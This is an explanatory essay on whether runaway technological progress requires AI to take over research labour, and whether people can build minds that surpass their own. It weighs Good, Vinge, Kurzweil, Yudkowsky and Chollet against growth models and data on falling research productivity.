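# Must AI come first? The argument that technology cannot outrun the human minds that create it

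## The argument and the objection, step by step

The precondition argument is that technology can advance far faster than it has in the past only if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over much of the thinking that produces it. This thinking, known as cognitive labour, includes choosing problems, having ideas, designing, coding, and interpreting and checking results. People still do nearly all of it. The number of people doing it grows by a few per cent a year, and they think about as fast as their grandparents did. A century of progress in a decade therefore seems to require thinkers of another kind. A natural reply, the bootstrapping objection, is that such a thinker would have to be cleverer than the people who built it, and that people cannot build anything cleverer than themselves.

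The first of these ideas is nearly as old as AI research. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected people to hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines once one machine was good enough to design a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted an "explosive development in science", by which he meant progress far faster than any before, during which human scientists might have to accept a lesser role.

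People still quote Good's (1965) version of the idea, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Yudkowsky (2013) begins *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with this passage. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Later writers mostly speak of superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

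The loop in Good's idea is called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help build their successors, which are then better at building the next ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term broadly, whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the loop fizzles out or explodes. The generation time is the time each pass through the loop takes.

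Runaway progress could also happen without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains and the world economy doubles in months, though the model has no mind smarter than an existing human. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century's worth of technology in under a decade once AI can substitute for human researchers, even without a loop of self-improvement. The precondition argument concerns both kinds of runaway progress.

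### The premises and who holds them

No single text sets out both the whole argument and the objection. The version below is reconstructed from several authors, few of whom accept every step.

1. Technical progress needs cognitive labour, and the supply of that labour sets its pace.
2. Humans now supply nearly all of it.
3. The number of human researchers, their speed of thought and their ability change slowly.
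4. So progress cannot for long run far ahead of its historical pace while humans do the thinking.
5. AI could supply the labour.
6. So AI is the precondition of runaway progress.

The bootstrapping objection adds two more:

7. An AI that set off runaway progress would have to surpass its makers.
8. Makers cannot make what surpasses them.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) gives the clearest statement of premises 1 and 2. Loosemore expects "just growth as usual" without an AI good enough to work in an AI research laboratory, because the depth and speed of human thought would still limit the rate. His evidence is anecdotal: companies complain that research staff are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. A 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, cited by Ord, offers some historical support. It covered roughly a million years and found that growth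 rates were about proportional to the population of the time. However, larger populations also meant more workers and bigger markets, so the finding does not isolate the effect of thinking.

Premise 2 is already less true of AI research than of other fields. Ord mentions AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems, though he considers these minor examples.

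In support of premise 3, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Yudkowsky points out that farming, science and computers all brought large gains, but humans could not reinvest those gains in bigger brains or faster neurons. Loosemore notes that nobody can copy a skilled adult, so every generation has to train its experts from scratch. Premise 3 is plausible only as a claim about minds, not tools, since a chemist with a computer gets through more work than one without.

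Step 4 has a mathematical version. Ord takes it from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is greater than 0 because each further percentage gain takes more effort as ideas get harder to find. If L stays constant, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Exponential growth continues only while the number of researchers keeps growing too, which is roughly what happened over the past two centuries.

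If AI does the research, its labour L is the available computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of its software. A now stands for that efficiency, so L = CA, and the exponent on A rises from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. With computing power constant, Ord can write this as dA/dt = kA^r, where the exponent r is the returns parameter. Progress is faster than exponential if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. Whether r exceeds 1 depends on whether λ is larger than β, which has to be measured. Because A now refers to software efficiency, the equation describes progress in AI software, and applying the result to medicine or materials requires further assumptions.

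Good is the early source for premise 5, and MacAskill and Moorhouse supply the numbers. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends would let the population of AI "researchers" grow 25-fold a year, a rate more than 500 times the human one. The comparison is a little lopsided, since it includes yearly improvements in the machines' hardware and software but not in the computers people use. It also assumes that the trends last until AI research effort matches the human total. Still, the gap would be very large even if either figure were off by several times.

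The step to 6 is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that no other source of cognitive labour would be enough. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the best-known statement of the view that greater intelligence must come first, Vinge also allowed for improved human biology and close links between people and computers. Good wrote in 1962 that if machines reached a limit, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women". Step 6 is therefore a forecast that AI is the only source likely to arrive soon and in quantity, which is reasonable given how long it takes to raise a child.

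Authors differ on how fast progress must be to count as runaway. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a tenfold acceleration in mind. Loosemore means a hundredfold or thousandfold acceleration, and would still call it runaway if it took a century to reach that level.

Premise 7 follows if one reads Good's definition as a requirement. If the machine that starts the explosion must far surpass any person, then somebody has to build a machine that far surpasses its builder. Premise 8 comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library. The news site Mind Matters (2018) quotes his claim that a single human brain "is not capable of designing a greater intelligence than itself". His evidence is that, out of billions of brains, none has done it.

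The objection does not refute the precondition argument. A person can accept all eight steps and reach the gloomy conclusion that progress never runs away, because only AI could make it do so and nobody can build that AI.

### Ways to surpass a maker

Much depends on what "surpass" means in premises 7 and 8. It has at least four senses.

A machine can think faster than its makers. A pocket calculator does long division in a tiny fraction of the time its designer would need. In this sense premise 8 is plainly false, since engineers routinely speed up processes they already understand. Speed alone might also be enough for runaway progress. Loosemore imagines AI scientists who think a thousand times faster than humans and get from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky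 guesses more cautiously that progress might go only 50 times faster if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but their computers did not speed up to match. Neither figure is based on a measurement. What speed can achieve also depends on the kind of mind being sped up. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

A machine can also be copied. A tax program contains the knowledge of a few accountants and serves a million households on the same evening, though no copy knows more than the accountants did. Loosemore puts copying near the centre of his case, because an AI that became a world expert in some field could be copied into a community of experts as fast as its owners could find hardware. Ord's second equation describes this sort of growth. He points out that it is strictly a labour explosion, with more and cheaper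 work of human quality, and that a model of rising intelligence is still missing. Premise 8 does not apply here either, since no copy has to be cleverer than anyone.

In a stronger sense, a program surpasses its makers if it is better than they are in one field. The chess program on an ordinary phone beats the people who wrote it. By 1962, Good had noticed something similar in programs that proved elementary theorems more neatly than their programmers would have. His example was the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal base angles. The program compared the triangle with its mirror image. Reflection swaps the two equal sides and leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the triangle is congruent to its reflection and the base angles must be equal. MIRI's later example is AlphaGo Zero, which became far stronger at Go than any human player after three days of playing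 against itself, without any record of human games. So premise 8 is false as a general rule about single fields. It remains open whether AI research is a field in the same sense as Go, where the rules determine who has won.

The last sense is being better in general. A grown woman outdoes her five-year-old at nearly everything that takes thought, and Good's ultraintelligent machine would outdo everyone in roughly the same way. Premise 8 has force here, because the calculator, the tax program and the chess program set no precedent for general superiority, and because nobody designed the adult. Parents sometimes have children cleverer than themselves, but by a process they did not invent and mostly do not understand.

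### One person or the whole research effort

It is also unclear whom the machine has to surpass. Good's definition compares it with one person, "any man however clever". MacAskill and Moorhouse compare AI with humanity's whole research effort, and measure its contribution by the number of remote human researchers needed to match it. These standards differ in practice, since no single engineer could design an airliner, with its engines and software, but aircraft manufacturers regularly do. The number of people is still an imperfect guide to what a group can achieve. Yudkowsky recalls that Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters.

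Runaway progress requires AI to add a great deal to the world's total research, so the relevant comparison is with all scientists together rather than with one person. Ten million copies of a machine no better than a competent researcher might outwork all the world's scientists, even though the machine would fail Good's test. A single expensive machine that passed the test could hardly affect the pace of science. However, the evidence for premise 8 covers only individual brains, and Chollet himself allows that civilisation as a whole may eventually produce AI more intelligent than one human.

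The objection is weakest when "surpass" means speed or number of copies, and much of its appeal comes from measuring "surpass" differently in premises 7 and 8. To use the same measure in both, a defender would have to claim that humanity as a whole cannot build anything better at general thinking than humanity as a whole. That claim is coherent, and calculators do not refute it. But premise 7 would then require more than is necessary, since Hanson's economy of copied human minds would have runaway growth without any such machine.

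The main views can be sorted by the premises they defend or deny. Vinge and others who believe that human minds set the pace of progress defend premises 1 to 3 and draw the conclusion in step 6. Chollet and others who believe that no mind can build a better one defend premise 8. The philosopher David Chalmers and others who think the first machine only needs to match its makers deny premise 7. People who think research depends on more than thought accept that progress needs cognitive labour, but deny the second half of premise 1, that the supply of this labour sets the pace. The futurist Anders Sandberg has listed other things that might set it, including experiments, investment and hardware.

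## The view that human minds set the pace, so AI must come first

The computing power that a dollar buys has risen along a fairly smooth curve for decades. Forecasts of runaway progress often start by extending that curve until machines match a human brain and then exceed it a billionfold. People who believe that human minds set the pace argue that engineers had to find every improvement behind the curve, and that it will keep rising only while somebody keeps finding more.

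### A future in which people still do the design work

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and older ways of forecasting stop working. In his 1993 essay he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also imagined a world in which it never came, perhaps because the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right, or because a single neuron did far more computing than most people supposed. In the second case, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain.

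In such a world, Vinge expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because of "our inability to automate the design work needed to support further hardware improvements". People would own some very powerful machines but be unable to improve them further. He thought this would probably look like a golden age, but that it would also be an end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had forecast a similar future, and had accepted that the arrival of greater-than-human minds would overturn his forecast.

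Judged by its date, the prediction did not do well. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that single-processor speed had fallen off its trend in 2004, but that the number of transistors on a given area of chip was still on track. This is not a clean test of Vinge's claim, because engineers automated part of the design work. The largest processor Yudkowsky mentions had over two billion transistors, too many to lay out without a computer's help. Chip companies also hired far more researchers, and economists have since estimated how many.

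Vinge based his reasoning on evolution. Animals can adapt only as fast as natural selection works, and every variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. In a similar comparison, Yudkowsky writes that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. On this account, the pace of invention jumped when a better kind of problem solver appeared, and another jump of that size would require another new kind of problem solver.

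### Kurzweil's law and its critics

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil takes the opposite view, that acceleration is a property of technology itself. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that every evolutionary process uses the methods of one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the exponent itself grows. Any one approach eventually reaches its limits, but another takes its place.

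Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology on this curve, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He therefore expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to end by 2019 but the larger trend to continue. He forecast that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

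Yudkowsky once asked him why the curve kept the same slope even after the point where a cheap computer had the power of a billion human brains. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence was what would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky thinks this has the causes the wrong way round, since the rate at which chips improve ought to be "a function of the engineers". Suppose chips double in speed every 18 months while the people designing them think at a constant rate. If the designers themselves ran on those chips, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it nine and the one after that four and a half, and the total would never exceed three years. Yudkowsky does not believe the figure. He believes only that faster designers would break the old trend upwards. (He also grants that Kurzweil was answering off the cuff.)

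Economists call this type of argument the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment had held while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation, and that it shifted when the bank stopped trying. A pattern seen under one set of conditions can fail under another, so a forecaster has to model the behaviour that produces it. Moore's law has been measured only while the engineers were human, so it might not hold if AI did the engineering.

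Nobody can measure how difficult the next chip is to invent, which makes this approach harder to test than one based on counting transistors. Hanson objects that such abstractions are easy to make up and that forecasters should first show their value on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replies with an extreme case. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours would live through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours, and he finds it hard to believe that they would still need a year and a half to design the next chip. This is a persuasive argument that faster minds would speed up progress, but it leaves out the time it takes to build a factory.

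Despite his law, Kurzweil agrees that unaided human minds would eventually hold progress back. He asks whether humans will reach a point where they cannot think fast enough to keep up, and answers, "With regard to unenhanced humans, clearly so." He expects a new population of scientists with mostly nonbiological brains, a thousand times faster and a thousand times more intelligent, to sustain the acceleration past that point. He treats the arrival of these minds as the next step of a dependable trend, whereas Yudkowsky treats it as something that people have to bring about and might not.

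Another critic, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann, denies that progress has sped up at all. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. Nordmann was born in 1956 and can point mainly to information technology and the birth-control pill. The comparison depends heavily on which inventions one counts. But if Nordmann is roughly right, this supports the case that human minds limit progress, because one would expect a steady or slowing pace from a species whose brains have stayed the same.

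Nordmann's explanation of Moore's law is more useful than his example about his grandmother. He argues that the law held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums on research to meet it. On that view, the curve is smooth partly because of decisions about how much research to fund. Kurzweil had considered a version of this idea and wanted a deeper explanation. His strongest evidence against it is that the curve of computing power per dollar began decades before there was an industry to plan it.

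In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, suspects that Kurzweil built that longer curve by choosing points that fit. Someone using the same method could pick Sputnik, the Moon landings, the space shuttle and a few failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration is inexorably winding down. Lanier accepts that exponential growth happens, but not that it continues forever. He gives the example of dinosaurs, which probably grew at an accelerating rate while they competed over size but never became as large as the universe.

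Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, adds that faster hardware does not bring better software. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files. His new laptop was faster in every respect but took all night, because disk capacity had grown more quickly than the speed of the connections to the disks. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome such problems without further intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee.

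Lanier was too pessimistic about software. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran 11.8 billion operations a second. Yudkowsky cites a later program that reached 3,202 on a desktop processor with about a fifth of that computing power. People achieved this by finding better methods, which supports Lanier's point that hardware alone is not enough. He also wrote that humans had shown no evidence that they could write software able to design its own successors. That remark is out of date, because AI systems now help write the code for new ones.

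### Growth when all the researchers are human

The economic version of the argument replaces talk of trends with Charles Jones's equation for what produces them:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

As before, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity, which depends on tools, training and organisation.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. Doubling the number of researchers would double their output if λ were 1, but increases it by only about 52 per cent if λ is 0.6.

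The size of β, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect, matters more. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever, as many growth models assume. If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help, but the percentage growth rate falls. If β is above 1, even the absolute yearly gain shrinks.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = δ · L^λ / A^β

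For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives the long-run rate:

g = λn / β

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, and the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology can grow by 6 per cent a year indefinitely. If the number of researchers then stops growing, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76. The first doubling takes 13 years, the second about 18 and the third about 23. Ten doublings take 625 years, against 116 at a steady 6 per cent. Progress keeps slowing but never stops, so Vinge's "end of progress" is too strong for this model.

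In this model, human researchers cannot produce runaway growth. To sustain growth of 60 per cent a year, ten times the rate in the example, their number would have to grow by 40 per cent a year, doubling in under two years.

The example also uses a favourable value of β. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) reports estimates of about 3 if λ is 1, and about 2 if λ is 0.75. With those values, 4 per cent more researchers a year would sustain growth of only 1.3 to 1.5 per cent, and with a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A would cut the growth rate by 75 per cent or more. In these estimates A stands for total factor productivity, the part of economic output that more labour and capital cannot explain. For some other measures of technology, β is much lower.

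### How much harder progress has become

The estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested whether a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For the American economy as a whole, they used the growth rate of total factor productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and similar intellectual products by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number the money could have hired. If the older growth models were right, research productivity would stay level.

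It fell nearly everywhere they looked.

| Area | Average yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, since the early 1970s | 6.8% |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% |
| Survival of cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Individual firms | about 10% |
| US economy, since the 1930s | 5.1% |

Chips are the best-known case. Transistor density grew by about 35 per cent a year for nearly half a century, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell about eighteen-fold, a figure unchanged in the published version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The industry sustained the growth by adding researchers, which also explains why hardware did not level off when Vinge thought it might.

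Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen across the US economy as a whole. Research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while productivity fell 41-fold. New fields kept opening, as electricity followed steam and gene editing followed the semiconductor, but they did not offset the decline within existing fields. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up that used the same method outside the United States and found a similar trend.

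A short comment, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objects to the word "harder". By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to some 32 million times its original level. The next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, a far bigger job than the first doubling, so it is unsurprising that it takes more people. On the figures of Bloom and colleagues, each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2 if λ is 1. The objection is fair, and Bloom and colleagues' paper allows that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. But the precondition argument is about rates of growth, so the change of wording does not weaken it.

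The cause is less certain. Research productivity could fall because the remaining ideas are harder, or because the research system makes poorer use of the people it adds. Yudkowsky suspects the second, and guesses that social factors dilute the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive. Bloom and colleagues favour the first, citing the economist Benjamin Jones's finding that inventors now work in larger teams and are older when they first patent, which suggests that people have more to learn before they reach the frontier. But their own ratio is consistent with both explanations. Harder ideas would also slow AIs doing research, and the philosopher David Thorstad has used the same figures to argue against an intelligence explosion.

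### A shrinking supply of minds

So far, the number of researchers in the equation has grown. Jones asks what happens if the population that supplies them shrinks. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman. In the 2019 United Nations figures he uses, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

Jones assumes that productivity initially grows by 1 per cent a year and that the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. With the estimates of β given above, income per person eventually levels off at 60 to 90 per cent above its present value, while humanity slowly dies out. He calls this the Empty Planet result. If the population stays constant instead, people keep producing new ideas and living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly.

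His model is deliberately simple. It assumes that everyone produces ideas, so it leaves out the possibility that a larger share of a shrinking population could become researchers, and he presents long-run decline as a possibility, not a forecast. Still, it shows that without a new source of cognitive labour, progress is not guaranteed to continue at its historical pace, let alone speed up.

### Other ways to lift the limit

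If human minds limit how fast technology advances, AI is not necessarily the only way past that limit. There could be more researchers, they could have better tools and institutions, or they could be cleverer.

Adding researchers is the most familiar remedy, but the weakest one for producing runaway progress. Countries could move a larger share of their people into research, including many talented people who never get the chance now. But to make technology grow ten times faster overnight, the world would need ten times as many researchers if λ is 1, and 46 times as many if λ is 0.6. It would then have to keep adding them rapidly to sustain that pace. The 23-fold rise in American research effort took about seven decades, and productivity growth was no higher at the end than at the start. Larger families would help, but slowly. On Jones's estimates, population growth of 1 per cent a year sustains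 growth in income per person of about a third of 1 per cent.

Better tools and institutions are a more serious rival. In the equation they raise δ, the output of each researcher. Because δ does not appear in the formula for long-run growth, a single improvement gives only a temporary boost, though it could be a large one. In the illustrative case, a tenfold rise in δ would lift growth from 6 to 60 per cent a year. The rate would halve within about five years and fall to 12 per cent after 25, but by then the world would have had some 90 years' worth of ordinary progress. With β at 3, the same rise would leave technology only about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have become.

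The question is whether any tool short of AI could do this. Vinge was optimistic about combinations of people and machines. He thought in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He proposed chess teams combining people and computers, software to make groups work better than their members, and the internet as a joint human and machine tool. Kurzweil wrote in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper, whereas computers now work out many details of their successors.

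American research productivity fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s, as computers and then the internet spread through laboratories. It rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, then fell again. Perhaps it would have fallen further without computers, but nothing in the data looks like a tenfold boost.

Defenders of the precondition argument reply that when a tool takes over part of the work, the part left to people sets the pace. If a tenth of research still needs a human, perfect tools for everything else make it at most ten times faster. To speed it up further, the tools have to take over the remaining thinking, and at that point most people would call them AI. This reply is sound within limits, but it can make the argument true by definition if any tool that speeds up research enough counts as AI.

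Institutions have a better historical record. Yudkowsky mentions a graph showing that the number of books written in Europe rose sharply after the invention of the printing press. Nordmann notes that productivity began to climb steeply around 1750 and credits the spread of capitalism. Hanson counts farming and industry among the few great jumps in the growth of the world economy. Human brains were essentially the same before and after each of these changes, so progress has sometimes sped up without a new kind of mind.

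The best reply is that such jumps worked largely by increasing the population. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Jones himself suggested this in 1995 to explain how technology could have grown exponentially even as ideas became harder to find. That loop no longer works as it did, because people in richer countries have fewer children. AI would restore it, since better technology could once again produce more researchers. The reply is less convincing for the printing press, which mainly helped existing minds share what they knew, and nobody can rule out another invention of that kind.

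Vinge took enhanced human intelligence more seriously than any other rival to AI. Of the four routes to superhuman intelligence in his essay, two enhance humans, through improved biology or close links with computers. In a third, large networks "wake up" together with their users, and only the fourth is a computer that thinks on its own. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. It would be odd to cite him for the view that AI must come first without mentioning this.

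Estimates of how far human enhancement could go are largely guesswork. Among people, brain size correlates with general mental ability at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition and other factors may explain part of that. Humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, yet no number of chimpanzees could do a scientist's work. Yudkowsky concludes, "with considerable handwaving", that better minds are worth more than faster or larger ones, which are worth more than extra minds of the same kind. If that is right, a few thousand greatly improved people might achieve more than millions of additional researchers. He also describes a scenario in which genetic engineering, drugs, brain implants and even cloning Einstein all disappoint.

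The main difficulty with the biological route is that a person with improved genes needs some twenty years to grow up and train before helping to design the next improvement. Ord shows that, however large each improvement is, growth cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Breeding or editing better scientists could speed up progress a great deal over a century or two, but not as quickly as most writers on runaway progress have in mind.

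Implants avoid the wait, because surgeons can fit them to adults. Vinge thought that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a link into the optic nerve might carry a million. Nordmann reports rates of 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. He scoffs at people who projected that trend forward until it exceeded the speed of speech, since sending each bit took great concentration and nobody knew enough about how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. Those figures are old, and the obstacle may have shrunk. But a faster link adds little to a person's thinking unless the machine at the other end does some of the thinking, and the more it does, the closer this route comes to AI supplying the labour.

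## The view that no mind can build a better one

Before AI can supply the labour, people have to build an AI good enough to do it. People began to doubt that this was possible about a century before the electronic computer was invented.

### Whether a machine can originate anything

In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She warned readers not to expect too much of it, because it had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". As an objection to AI, her remark means that a machine only carries out its programmers' ideas and therefore cannot get beyond them.

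Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in his paper on whether machines can think. He agreed that she had no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, but argued that this did not prove there could never be one. Babbage's engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the engine could have done so too, given the right program.

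Turing then took up a milder version of the objection, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had guessed what they would do instead of working it out. He had also put a small program on the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-digit number when given another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones. Surprise is weak evidence of intelligence, though, because dice also surprise the people who throw them.

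Turing's explanation of why people make the objection is more persuasive than his examples. He thought they mistakenly assume, as mathematicians and philosophers are especially prone to do, that a mind which learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. Real minds don't, and much of mathematics consists of drawing new consequences from assumptions that were already accepted. If a machine draws such consequences, its makers can learn something new from it, even if it originates nothing in Lovelace's sense.

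Turing's other answer was to change how the machine gets its abilities. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate sixty people would need fifty years to program an adult mind. He proposed writing something like a child's mind instead and then educating it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. This resembles evolution but should go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Turing wrote that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, so it would be odd to insist that the machine did only what people knew how to order it to do.

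Developers now make large neural networks in roughly this way. They write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers nobody chose individually. Lovelace's remark is true of the procedure, but it poorly describes what the finished network can do.

A defender of Lovelace could still argue that the teacher decides which answers are good, and so might limit the pupil to the teacher's own standard. Turing had no proof to the contrary. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, in which each neutron that enters sets off others. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. He thought most human minds respond to a new idea with, on average, less than one idea of their own, while a few develop it into a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could build a machine that does the same as those few, but admitted that his comparison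 was not a convincing argument that they could. Whether a pupil can surpass its teacher depends largely on what else it can learn from, such as fresh data or the rules of a game.

### Billions of brains

Chollet argues from history and makes no claim about what machines are. In a passage that Mind Matters quotes, he says that a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself. He calls this claim "purely empirical", since none of the billions of brains so far has done it. He makes an exception for civilisation as a whole, though he expects it to need a very long time, along with books, computers and mathematics. He does not think the resulting AIs will be able to develop anything greater than themselves, "no more than any of us can", as MIRI quotes him.

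A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online forum discussion of Chollet's essay, objects that the same reasoning would count against anyone ever solving an unsolved problem. Before anyone does something for the first time, many people have lived without doing it. By 1900, for example, billions of people had lived and none had flown an aeroplane.

The complaint is fair, although the commenter goes slightly too far in calling the argument vacuous. A long run of failures is some evidence that a thing is hard. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky explains (for a different purpose) a rule of Laplace's that puts a number on such evidence. After M successes and N failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

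(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After ten billion attempts without a success, the next attempt has about a one in ten billion chance of succeeding. But the same rule implies about a one in two chance that at least one of the next ten billion attempts will succeed. So even if every human life had been a fair trial, the record would not justify the claim that no mind can build a better one.

Very few of those lives were trials, because nobody could make a practical attempt at a thinking machine before there were computers. The people who have tried since then have mostly worked in groups. Chollet's premise is about a brain "on its own", but thousands of people build AI together, using computers, published research and large budgets.

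Chollet's claim about future AIs is harder to defend. An AI could use the same books, computers and mathematics as everyone else, and could work with people and other AIs, so it would not be a brain on its own. Yudkowsky spells out the principle Chollet seems to need, which is that if civilisation puts a lot of effort into a problem and gets only so far, no single agent can get much further alone. Chess computers were already a counterexample, and Yudkowsky asks why building AI should be an exception. Natural selection did not shape humans to design AI, and a machine might have a larger brain, think faster and have direct access to hardware it could program.

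Yudkowsky also tests arguments against superhuman minds by asking whether they would rule out humans. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but this sets no limit on what people can build. He thinks the differences among humans are an equally poor guide to how far minds can differ. If a complex ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too few for natural selection to build on, so the whole species tends to share complex abilities. Einstein had a better version of the ordinary human brain rather than a new kind of brain. This is a good reason to treat humans as a narrow sample of possible minds, though it does not show that people can build a mind outside that sample.

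Another reason for Chollet's view is that he doubts general intelligence exists. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. Chollet concludes that intelligence is always specialised, so that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but replies that most possible problems contain no pattern. In a world of such problems, a coin that had just landed heads a thousand times would be no more likely than before to land heads again. The real world does have patterns, and some minds can detect more kinds of them than others. For example, Laplace's rule can be used to estimate how often a coin lands heads, but not to detect that it is repeating the sequence heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon notice. "Better in general" therefore has a usable meaning, and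 Chollet needs it too, since his claim is about designing a *greater* intelligence.

Much of the disagreement is about pace. Chollet expects AIs to contribute to civilisation, and civilisation to use them to make better AIs. He thinks this loop has been running for a long time and that better brains will not change its character. Someone who believes this expects successive generations of AI to improve but doubts that progress will explode.

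### Programs that ran out of steam

Researchers have been trying to build self-improving programs since the beginning of AI. Self-improvement was one of seven topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name. For decades, programs learned for a while and then stalled, and some researchers began to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) weighs the arguments on both sides.

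The supposed fallacy is about what happens when a program works on itself, whether or not it has surpassed anyone. It differs from the similarly named bootstrapping objection, which is about the first machine to surpass its makers.

Hall found that early learning programs were of two kinds. Some learned from experience, but only within an area their programmers had fixed, while the more general ones gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in. The two that came closest to real self-improvement were AM and Eurisko, both by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts by varying those it already had, and Eurisko could also vary its own rules of thumb. Both appeared to work well at first but then stopped making progress.

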